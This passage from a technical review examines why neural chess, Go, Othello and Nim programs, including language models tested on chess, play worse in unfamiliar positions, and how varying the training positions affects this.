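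The 515-point drop that Ruoss and colleagues measured compares two separate Lichess ratings, so its size is uncertain too. These ratings can depend heavily on the opponents. Their largest network was rated 2895 in games against people but only 2299 in games mostly against programs. They give several possible reasons, including that people resign lost positions that programs would keep playing, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

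### Language models on random positions

General-purpose language models also learn chess from text, although nobody outside the companies that train them knows which games their training data includes. Pleiss and colleagues tested several of these models on the three kinds of positions described earlier, with 500 of each: those frequent in master games, those reached by random moves, and those made by placing pieces at random. Each model received each position as a line of text and had to recommend a move.

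Pleiss and colleagues measured the result in centipawn loss, how much a move worsens Stockfish's evaluation of the position in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum. Each cell below shows the average loss, then the share of illegal moves.

| Model | Frequent in master games | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 / 3.0% | 441 / 21.0% | 838 / 65.0% |
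| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 / 0% | 70 / 0% | 287 / 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 / 0.2% | 207 / 8.2% | 729 / 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 / 2.2% | 434 / 17.0% | 830 / 72.0% |
| Leela, with two seconds of search | 4 / 0% | 18 / 0% | 54 / 0% |

The GPT-5 figures use moves written as a start and a target square, and those for Gemini and Claude use ordinary chess notation, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Leela's middle figure is calculated from its published average over all three groups. Pleiss and colleagues collected the GPT-5 answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. The table describes those versions at those settings, and newer models may do better.

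Every language model did much worse as the positions became less familiar, but so did Leela, a specialized chess engine. Leela's loss rose about 14-fold, from 3.91 to 53.73, only slightly less than the roughly 15-fold rise for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The less familiar positions are probably also harder, since a single move on a board full of exposed pieces can gain or lose a queen. Leela's loss reflects unfamiliarity as well as difficulty, because Leela learned from ordinary games rather than random boards.

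To account for the difficulty of the positions, Pleiss and colleagues also divided each model's loss on its legal moves by the loss from choosing legal moves at random. None of the GPT models without substantial reasoning beat random choice on boards with randomly placed pieces. This result is stronger evidence than the raw loss, but the measure excludes positions where the model's move was illegal, and these differ between models.

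Illegal moves are the cleaner evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a legal move doesn't have to be good. The comparison is still uneven, though, because the player to move was in check in 54% of the random boards and 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. Positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards, depending on the model.

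GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had trouble with the random boards almost only when there was a check. It chose illegal moves in 21.9% of the random boards with a check and in 0.9% of those without one. The other models did worse on the random boards even when there was no check. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o, an older model, chose illegal moves in 32.7% of those reached by random moves and in 51.7% of those with randomly placed pieces.

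The problem with checks suggests a possible spurious feature. In ordinary positions, a move that follows the normal pattern of its piece is nearly always legal, so a model can do well without tracking whether the king is under attack. This shortcut would fail on boards with many checks. The four illegal moves that Mészáros and colleagues found in their unfamiliar puzzles also fit this idea, because each moved a pinned piece, one that could not leave its place without exposing the king. But the same network handled pins correctly in the great majority of the 342 puzzles that contained one, so it must have learned much more than the shortcut. Nobody has shown that the language models use the shortcut either.

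Two technical problems affect the comparison. First, Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 40% of its answers on the random boards. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves there from 72.0% to 54.3%. Second, language models process common strings of characters as single units, and the text for a strange board may break into smaller, less familiar units. A model could then get the positions of the pieces wrong before choosing a move. Pleiss and colleagues checked that the results hold for a second way of writing the moves, but they did not try another way of describing the board.

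Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helped in all three groups. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 with randomly placed pieces. Its average loss fell by 77%, 85% and 65% respectively. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the gain per token was smallest on the random boards, and they suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. This seems too strong, because illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4% on the random boards and disappeared after random moves, which is hard to explain if the model was only retrieving positions it had seen. More likely, GPT-5 can work out the rules step by step but often doesn't when it has to answer at once.

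Good moves in familiar positions don't prove that a model memorized them. In one example from Pleiss and colleagues, Black has to answer 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning chose 3...a6, the standard reply in opening books, and so did Leela, which learned only from games against itself.

### Imitation of weak players

Training a network to imitate people can also make it play badly after a strange opening. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, known as Chess-GPT, only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. Weak and strong players make different moves, so a model can predict better by estimating the players' skill.

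To test whether a chess model represents player skill, Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger, 16-layer model and 69.3% for an untrained model of the same design. Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak players to get a direction that should represent skill. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make the model predict weaker ones.

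The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began from the standard position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage score, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
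| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After random moves, the larger model's score fell by 52.9 points, and adding the skill direction restored half of that loss (26.5 points). The smaller model recovered 46% of its loss. Adding the direction hardly helped in games from the standard start. We would expect this if the models could play better after a random opening but were predicting the moves of weak players. In Karvonen's test on 4,000 games with random openings, the skill probe classified 99.4% as games between weak players.

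The recovery may be somewhat overstated, because Karvonen tried several strengths and layers for the intervention and reported the best result for each case. About half the loss remains even with the intervention, perhaps because the models have trouble with the unusual positions themselves, or because the skill direction, which came from ordinary games, doesn't fit those positions very well.

Whether this skill estimate is spurious depends on what the model is for. In Lichess games, nonsensical opening moves are a good sign of a weak player, so the estimate makes the model's predictions more accurate. If we want the model to win from a random position, the estimate is misleading, because the opening moves have no bearing on how well the model should play from then on. The estimate is in effect a co-occurrence feature, since strange positions and weak play usually occur together.

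Imitating weak players can't explain the results of Mészáros and colleagues, because their network learned Stockfish's choice in every position, including positions from weak players' games, and saw only the current board. Chess-GPT is more like the general language models, which learned from human text and might treat a chaotic board as a beginner's game. That could explain some of their poor moves but probably not their illegal ones, since Chess-GPT made legal moves more than 98% of the time even with skill subtracted.

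### Why a drop in play doesn't identify a feature

A network can play worse in unfamiliar positions without having any spurious features. Suppose a network finds a good move in 80% of all positions by general principles, and lookup features for common openings raise this to 95% in familiar positions. These features stay inactive in unfamiliar positions, so the network finds a good move there only 80% of the time. The features would be spurious only if they also responded to positions that merely resemble the openings and triggered wrong moves there, which might lower the figure to 70%.

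A test of play gives the 95% and either the 80% or the 70%. To tell the two cases apart, we also need to know how well the network would play in the unfamiliar positions with the lookup features switched off. We can't tell from the tournament results whether the network lost 237 points in Chess960 because the lookup features didn't help, because they responded wrongly, because the castling moves were unfamiliar, or because of some mixture of these.

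The language-model results have the same gap, and researchers can't easily close it because the companies don't release the models' weights. Lomasov and colleagues had access to the network but only read its activations, so their results don't show which features affect its moves. Karvonen came closest by changing the activations and measuring the effect from both kinds of start. The experiment shows that skill-related activity influences play after a random opening, but not what in the opening triggers it. The cause could be the odd pawn structure, the undeveloped pieces or the sequence of bad moves. Since Chess-GPT reads the whole game, researchers could compare sensible and senseless move orders that lead to the same board. If the skill estimate and the quality of play differed, the board alone could not explain the difference.

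## Gaps left by self-play

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the unfamiliar positions. Self-play also leaves some positions unfamiliar, because the program's own moves determine which positions it trains on. If it rarely plays a certain move, it trains on few of the positions that follow. Its evaluation of them may then stay inaccurate, and an evaluation that is too low can keep it from playing the move.

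### How a preference grows

AlphaZero builds its search one simulation at a time. At each position in the search, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives that move, *n*(*a*) is the number of earlier simulations that followed it, *N* is the total number of earlier simulations for all moves, and *c* is a constant. After 800 simulations, the share that followed each move becomes the training target for the policy network.

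If two moves have the same average evaluation, the search divides its visits between them in proportion to *P*, and training roughly preserves the network's preference. Even a small difference in evaluation shifts that preference. Suppose there are only two moves, the policy network initially gives each 50%, *c* is 1.5, and the first move's evaluation stays 0.05 higher on the scale from −1 to +1. The first move gets about 70% of the visits. Once the network has learned that share, the next search gives the move 83%, and the one after that 91%.

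If the first move really is better, training should strengthen the preference for it. But the value network's estimate may be off by 0.05. As the preference grows, fewer games follow the second move, so the value network trains on fewer results that could correct the error.

McGrath and colleagues describe two settings that limit this loop in AlphaZero's chess training. For the first 30 plies, the program picks its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. It also adds noise to the policy network's probabilities before searching, so each becomes 0.75*P* + 0.25*η*, where the *η*'s are random numbers that sum to 1. White has 20 legal first moves, so the noise gives each 1.25% on average, but much more in some games and almost nothing in others.

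The noise only makes the search explore a neglected move. If the value network gives the resulting positions low values, the move gets few further visits and the program will probably not play it. The noise can therefore correct a policy network that underrates a move, but it is less likely to help when the value network also underrates the resulting positions. After the 30th ply, the program always plays the most visited move, so middlegames and endgames get less variety than openings.

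Rare positions also drop out of the training data quickly. AlphaZero trains on the latest million positions from self-play, which come from at least about 33,000 games because each game supplies at most 30 positions on average. A kind of position that arises in one game in a million will usually be absent.

### AlphaZero's opening preferences

McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of AlphaZero's first moves using the entropy of the policy network's probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Before training, all 20 moves are about equally likely, so the entropy is 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, it had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs, equivalent to choosing evenly among seven or eight moves.

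Most of the change came early. The probabilities stayed roughly even for the first 25,000 steps, then the network adopted 1.e4 within about 10,000 steps. Over a similar period, the combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. After 1.e4 e5, the probabilities of 2.Nf3 and 2.d4 both rose at first, but the probability of 2.d4 fell again almost as quickly.

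Human players' first moves instead became more varied over time. In games from before 1800, White's first move had an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone played 1.e4. By the end of the twentieth century, entropy in top-level play had risen to 1.87 bits. Self-play produced more variety at the first move than expert games did. The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaZero's variety, because the added noise and random choices keep some probability on every move.

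The runs did not all settle on the same openings. The table shows the policy network's probabilities for Black's reply to 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez, across four runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

McGrath and colleagues don't consider either 3...Nf6 or 3...a6 a mistake, since the two replies are about equally good in theory. But the choice changes which positions the network trains on. The move 3...Nf6 often leads to an early exchange of queens, so runs 2 and 3 probably contained more such positions. A lookup feature for the position after 3...a6 would have been more useful in runs 1 and 4. Researchers could test whether each network is less accurate after the reply it played less often by comparing how well all four evaluate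 positions from both lines.

### Chess endgames checked against perfect play

Tablebases store the computed result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela in endings with three and four pieces, counting the kings. They tested every position in which a player could make a mistake, meaning a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delayed a win did not count.

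They compared a strong network with a weak one saved after only 60 updates in the same training run. The table gives the percentage of positions in which each made a mistake, calculated from their counts. "With search" means 400 simulations per move.

| Pieces besides the kings | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against none | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
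| Rook against none | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against none | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 7.3 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 8.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0018 |
| Queen against rook | 8.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.0029 |
| Pawn against queen | 10.4 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Pawn against rook | 11.7 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.0036 |
| Pawn against pawn | 10.0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.0089 |

Across all four-piece endings, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%. These rates are low for a test that includes every legal arrangement, however unlikely in a real game. The strong network is also larger, so the difference isn't due to training alone.

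Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by "decision depth" to look for a pattern in the mistakes. For a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate with best play, and for a drawn one, the length of the longest loss that a wrong move could lead to. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes at depths that were rare in the tablebase, even small ones. In a thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) found the same relation in a sample of five-piece positions with queen and rook against queen.

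The network may make these mistakes because it had little practice with the positions, but this is a guess until someone counts the positions in Leela's training games. Haque and colleagues leave that count to future work. A tablebase can't replace it, because it lists each position once, while self-play games reach some endings far more often than others.

Their figures also show higher error rates for the rarer result in several endings, which may be a sign of a spurious feature. In endings with queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the strong network went wrong in 2.0% of the draws but 0.15% of the wins. In Haque's five-piece sample, where draws were also in the minority, the rates were 5.2% and 1.1%. With queen against queen and rook against rook, draws are more common than wins, and the network had a higher error rate in the wins. A network would behave like this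 if it had learned a co-occurrence feature, the usual result for each set of pieces, and relied on it too much. But in endings with a pawn on each side, the error rates for wins and draws are almost the same. The positions with the rarer result may also be harder, for example because only one move saves the game.

The number of pieces also gives mixed evidence. The strong network's average error rate was 0.009% with three pieces, 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. If only the total amount of practice mattered, the error rate would be highest with three pieces, because captures remove one piece at a time and every game that reaches three pieces has already passed through five and four. But there are also vastly more five-piece positions, so the network has seen a much smaller fraction of them, and their tactics are more complicated.

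Self-play can also stop before an endgame begins. In 80% of the AlphaZero games that McGrath and colleagues describe, a player resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. A lone king has practically no chance against a queen, so nearly all such endings must have come from the other 20% of games. Leela's training may have used a different rule. If the rule was similar, it did no visible harm, because the strong network made no mistakes in the two most one-sided endings. Its mistakes came mostly in endings where both sides still had chances, which gives a player less reason to resign.

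### Encircling groups in Go

In Go, a group of stones survives if its owner can keep the opponent from filling all of its liberties. Sometimes a group forms a large ring around some of the opponent's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, can fail to detect that such a ring is about to be captured.

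Researchers found a mistake in KataGo's judgment by training an opponent against a fixed copy of the program. The opponent learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Self-play leads a program toward positions that it already rates as good for both sides, whereas this opponent learned to seek positions that KataGo misjudged. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is well beyond human strength, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. Most amateurs can beat the opponent, so it did not win by playing Go well. Other strong Go programs made the same mistake, and human experts learned to exploit it.

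According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developer suggests that ring-shaped groups are hard for a network to judge and normally very rare. Self-play could keep them rare. If both sides wrongly evaluate such a group as safe, neither will try to capture it, so the games will seldom produce a result that corrects the error.

The developer then began some of KataGo's self-play games from positions with such groups, which made it possible to test the explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined the results in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* These games made up only 0.08% of self-play at first and later a few tenths of a percent, but the new networks defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained further opponents, which still won with large encircling groups of somewhat different shapes. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo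 network at 4,096 simulations per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations per move.

A separate experiment alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each opponent it had practised against. But the ninth opponent, which it had not yet practised against, won 42% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move.

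KataGo improved on the shapes it had practised but stayed weak on others that people find about equally easy. If the errors came only from too few examples of encircling groups, so much practice should have removed most of them. KataGo may have learned detectors for particular shapes rather than a principle that covers all of them. But these tests measure play, so they don't identify the features involved. Each new shape may also have been rare in training, even if encircling groups as a whole were not.

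The network's design was another possible cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information only between nearby points in each layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points, but opponents still beat it with encircling groups. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an equal with the same habits may not explore enough. This is plausible, but the experiment is only evidence against the design explanation. It doesn't confirm that self-play is the cause, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Training a comparable network on positions from many different players would be a more direct test.

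### Nim, where the rule itself is hard to learn

A program can also play badly in positions that occur in every game it trains on. The clearest case is Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones.

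For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first and last columns contain an odd number of ones, so the player to move can win by taking the whole heap of nine, which leaves an even number of ones in every column.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity (whether a count is odd or even) from examples because it depends on every part of the input. If one heap in Nim is hidden, the other heaps give almost no evidence of who is winning, whereas in chess an extra queen on the visible half of a board would be good evidence of who is ahead.

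In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network predicted the winner correctly in about 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% of six-heap positions and close to 50% of seven-heap positions. With seven heaps, the policy network chose winning moves hardly more often than random play would.

The value network's figures need a baseline other than 50%. In the five-heap game, 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would also be right 90% of the time. In the seven-heap game, it would be right about 94% of the time. Good players' games contain a much more even mix of won and lost positions, because every winning move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Some of the value network's errors could therefore come from a difference between its training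 games and the test positions after all.

Every training game begins with the starting position, so lack of exposure can't explain why the networks evaluate it poorly. In the seven-heap game, this position has three winning moves, but the trained policy network gave nearly the same probability to every legal move, and the value network rated the positions after its four preferred moves close to zero. A possible cause is that the results of early self-play games were too unreliable to learn from.

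In the first of two control experiments on the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. Under the same training settings, the tables chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. So self-play could provide enough information for good play on a small board, at least when the program stored each position separately.

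For the other control, Zhou and Riis gave each heap to one of the players, who could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds of training. They conclude that parity is the main obstacle. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate parity, because the new game is much simpler in every respect.

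Memorizing common positions seems to matter in Nim as well. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes all nine counters from the last heap. After two counters were removed from the heap of seven, the only winning move was to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. This could be a lookup feature for the starting position that also responds to similar positions, although the network favored taking eight counters rather than nine.

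Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the right move in every position. Their example is a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking one or two counters from the larger heap, depending on whether the number of single-counter heaps is odd or even. After that, every heap has one counter and all moves are equivalent. A program that has memorized the first move will win every time, but it may not have learned to compute parity and may fail if the number of heaps changes.

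### When search hides the network's errors

Search can let a program play well even when its network makes frequent mistakes. In the four-piece chess endings, Leela's strong network made mistakes in 47,581 of about 20.6 million positions. With 400 simulations per move, the number fell to 714, and with 1,600 it fell to 89. Pleiss and colleagues measured a small centipawn loss for Leela on random boards, but they used two seconds of search, which may have hidden larger errors in its network.

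The formula for choosing simulations explains much of this. As a move collects visits, the term with *P* shrinks, so the average evaluation *Q* increasingly determines which moves the search explores. In one ending from Haque and colleagues, the policy network gave a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The value network rated the winning move 0.35 and the other 0.01, and the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

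The search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one if the value network misjudges the position. In an ending with one pawn on each side, White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, and the policy network gave this move a slightly higher probability than any other. The value network gave it 0.11, compared with 0.15 for a king move that only draws, so the search chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. After the pawn advance, both pawns eventually become queens, and White wins the black queen with a series of checks. The value network evaluated the position as winning only near the end of this line. The search reached those later positions after about 2,200 simulations and chose the pawn move from 2,700 onward.

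More search isn't always enough at practical speeds. In one of Haque's five-piece positions, the program chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until about 80,000. The network's mistakes were more common at decision depths with few positions, but Haque found no such relation once the program searched. The remaining mistakes in the four-piece endings were all at large decision depths, where the search would have to look furthest ahead. A test of the whole program can therefore miss the pattern of errors in its network.

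Search works worst when the policy network gives the right move almost no probability. In the five-heap Nim position where the network favored taking eight counters, the value network correctly rated that move as losing. But the winning move got only one of the first 65,536 simulations, and about nine of the first 4.2 million. Noise added during training would sometimes have led the search to try it, but Zhou and Riis switch the noise off for tests. In a chess position they describe, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. The policy network had given the right first move a probability of 16.5%, so a low probability can't be the whole explanation.

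Go networks also make some errors that search can fix and others that it can't easily fix. Tseng and colleagues trained one opponent that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason, and the trick became less effective as KataGo searched more. More search helped much less with the encirclement errors. A few more plies in a chess ending may lead to a checkmate or a promotion that the network evaluates correctly, but in Go the search may have to continue until the ring is almost captured, and KataGo's network can misjudge every position on the way.

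## What changes when the training positions change

If frequent positions cause spurious features, changing how often a network sees each position should change the features it learns. Changing the training data is therefore the most direct test of the hypothesis. Engineers have often changed this data, but usually to make a program stronger, so they have measured playing strength far more often than features. Most of these changes also altered something besides the mix of positions.

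### Championship games and random games in Othello

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal games. They argue that predicting a legal next move is too easy a test. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and gives all seven columns the same probability would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

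Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. In their compression test, two move orders lead to the same Othello board. The model generates 30 continuations after the first order, using only moves it gives a probability above 1%. If it gives any of those moves 1% or less after the second order, the pair scores zero.

The distinction test compares two move sequences that lead to different boards, so some continuations are legal after one sequence but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows only after the correct sequence. Precision is the share of differences in the model's output that match real differences in which continuations are legal.

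| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games did far better on every measure. The championship model almost never treated two move orders that lead to the same position as equivalent, as we would expect if it had memorized openings as sequences of moves.

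But the compression score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. Vafa and colleagues took the boards from 1,000 simulated random games and kept those that at least two games reached, so nearly all must come from the opening, with about 50 moves still to play. Thirty continuations contain about 1,500 moves. If one move in a thousand fell below the 1% threshold after the second move order, the model would pass 22% of the time. A model of random play has few such borderline cases, because with ten legal moves it should give each about 10%. A model of expert play gives many poor but legal moves a probability near 1%, so a tiny difference in probability between the two move orders can cause a failure.

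Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves and counted the games in which the model never made an illegal move.

| Moves replaced at random | Championship model | Random-game model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

They conclude that the championship model fails immediately. However, Li and colleagues had already found that 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal in ordinary championship games. At that rate, a game in which the model chooses 54 of the 60 moves would be entirely legal about 6% of the time, which is close to the 5% in the table. Replacing a few moves may therefore do little more than take the model out of the lines it would normally choose and return it to its usual error rate. When half of the moves are replaced, the result implies an error rate of about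 14% per move, so unfamiliar play does seem to make the model worse. That estimate is rough because it depends on very few legal games.

The two training sets differ in size and in what a model must learn to predict, as well as in the spread of positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 random ones, about 180 times as many, including those kept for testing. The games average 59.8 and 60.0 moves respectively, so the random set gives a model far more examples of legal moves. The best prediction for a random game gives every legal move the same probability, which requires knowing exactly which moves are legal. In championship games, illegal moves never occur and terrible legal moves hardly ever do, so a model gains little by distinguishing them.

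The taxi-route experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that the number of examples isn't the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions through Manhattan. A model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression and 0.20 for distinction recall. A much larger model trained on 31 million slightly varied routes scored 0.05 and 0.24, so more data of nearly the same kind hardly helped. Another model of that size, trained on 91 million random walks, scored 0.50 and 1.00. This suggests that the spread of routes matters, although the random walks were also the largest dataset.

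Li and colleagues withheld training games that began with one first move, C5, but kept the total at 20 million games. The share of illegal predictions rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%. If a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the additional errors came from those games, their error rate would still be only about 0.05%.

But the experiment is a weak test of spurious features other than memorized move lists. The four first moves are equivalent by symmetry, and players in the remaining games can still play C5 later, so the network still trained on much the same range of arrangements. The games were also random, so there were no popular openings to withhold. Withholding a popular opening from championship games would be a harder test.

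### Removing duplicates and skipping early plies

Removing duplicate positions makes lookup features for openings much less useful, but the right way to remove them depends on the training target. In ChessBench, every copy of a position would have the same Stockfish estimate, so deleting the extra copies changes only how often each position appears. When a network learns from game results, the copies have different targets. Keeping one copy at random could label the starting position as a win for Black, so engineers would have to average the results instead.

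No published study seems to compare otherwise identical chess networks trained with and without duplicate positions, so the gain from removing duplicates is unknown. AlphaGo's use of one position per game is the closest case, but it also changed the number of independent game results.

Skipping the early plies removes openings altogether. Poupart did this to collect positions for autoencoders, as did Jiao and colleagues, but neither used it to train a network that has to play. Without an opening book, a playing network trained this way would begin every game by evaluating positions absent from its training data. Skipping plies, like removing duplicates, leaves recurring structures such as castled kings in the data.

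### Starting self-play from other positions

A self-play program can get more varied practice if its games don't all begin from the same position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which starts each game from the normal starting position with a fixed probability and otherwise from a position picked at random from an archive. In two versions, the archive contains positions from earlier games, while in two others it contains positions that the search considered, whether or not a game reached them.

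In 9×9 Go, the four versions won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training, and 64% to 67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 48% to 58% halfway through and 59% to 64% at the end. They saw fewer distinct positions than AlphaZero near the start of the game and more later in the game.

Trudeau and Bowling then had each program play 500 games from the normal starting position and measured the mean squared error of its value network. In 9×9 Go, the error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit predicted the results of such games more accurately, even though fewer of its training games started from that position.

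Trudeau and Bowling also measured the error on positions that the search considered, many of which never occurred in the games. If varied practice helps most with less familiar positions, the error should fall further on these. In 9×9 Go, it fell by 27% to 32% on the search positions and by 18% to 27% on the game positions. The difference could also arise because the search positions were played out without random moves. This makes the results easier to predict, so there is less error to begin with and the same reduction is a larger percentage of it.

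The number of independent game results changed too. A game that starts halfway through is shorter, so the program completes more games for the same number of positions. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit completed more than 147 games per training step and AlphaZero about 75. Trudeau and Bowling suggest this may be why Go-Exploit's value network was more accurate, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of more varied positions.

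KataGo also varies its starting positions. It chooses the first few moves of a game from the policy network's probabilities, without search, and it sometimes returns to an earlier position in a game and tries another move. When Trudeau and Bowling added these methods to AlphaZero in Connect Four, the program learned slightly faster, but the gain was much smaller than with Go-Exploit.

Developers can also choose the starting positions by hand. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm's blog, describes a special KataGo run for one famously difficult Go problem. About a sixth of the games devoted to the problem began from its initial position, and the rest began from positions in attempted solutions. These solutions contain far more late positions than early ones, so choosing among them evenly would have filled the training set with nearly finished games. The developers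 made each later position less likely to be chosen, so that every move number came up about equally often.

### Returning to misjudged positions

Go-Exploit treats every position in its archive alike, including those that the network already understands. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead favoured positions where the program's evaluation differed most from the result. They defined the regret of the position at ply *t* of a game that lasts until ply *T* as

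*R*(*s*_t) = (1 / (*T* − *t*)) Σ (*V*(*s*_i) − *z*)²,

where the sum runs from *t* to *T*, *V* is the search's evaluation of the chosen move and *z* is the result. A network learns to rank positions by regret, and the program keeps the worst 100 in a buffer. Half of the games begin from this buffer, with each position's probability proportional to *R*¹⁰. A position with twice the regret of another is therefore about a thousand times as likely to be chosen.

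After training, this program was 76 Elo stronger than AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, 70 in 10×10 Othello and 84 in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board. Its lead over Go-Exploit in the same games was 96, 50 and 122 Elo. Go-Exploit had therefore fallen behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex by the end of training, whereas in Trudeau and Bowling's experiment it was still ahead in Go. Tsai and colleagues suggest that almost any position is instructive early in training but few are later.

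Their experiment with an already strong 9×9 Go network is more informative about the hypothesis. The network won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of layer blocks. After further training, it won 70.2% with ordinary self-play, 69.2% with Go-Exploit, and 78.2% when the training games started from high-regret positions. The network could evidently still improve, but it needed different starting positions. The gain is unlikely to come from shorter games providing more independent results, because Go-Exploit also plays shorter games and produced no gain.

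Tsai and colleagues also report that the average regret of positions in the buffer fell, for example from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go. They take this as confirmation that the program corrected its mistakes, but some of the fall would occur without any learning. A position can enter the buffer because one game happened to end badly, and a repeat of the game will often go better. The program also discards the positions with the lowest regret, which biases a comparison of regret at entry and removal towards a fall.

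The same problem affects any method that gives more weight to surprising positions. A large error can mean that the network evaluated the position wrongly or that a player blundered later, and more training on the position corrects only the wrong evaluation. Tsai and colleagues did not check which features changed, so the network may have learned better principles or just more exceptions.

### Chess960 games in training

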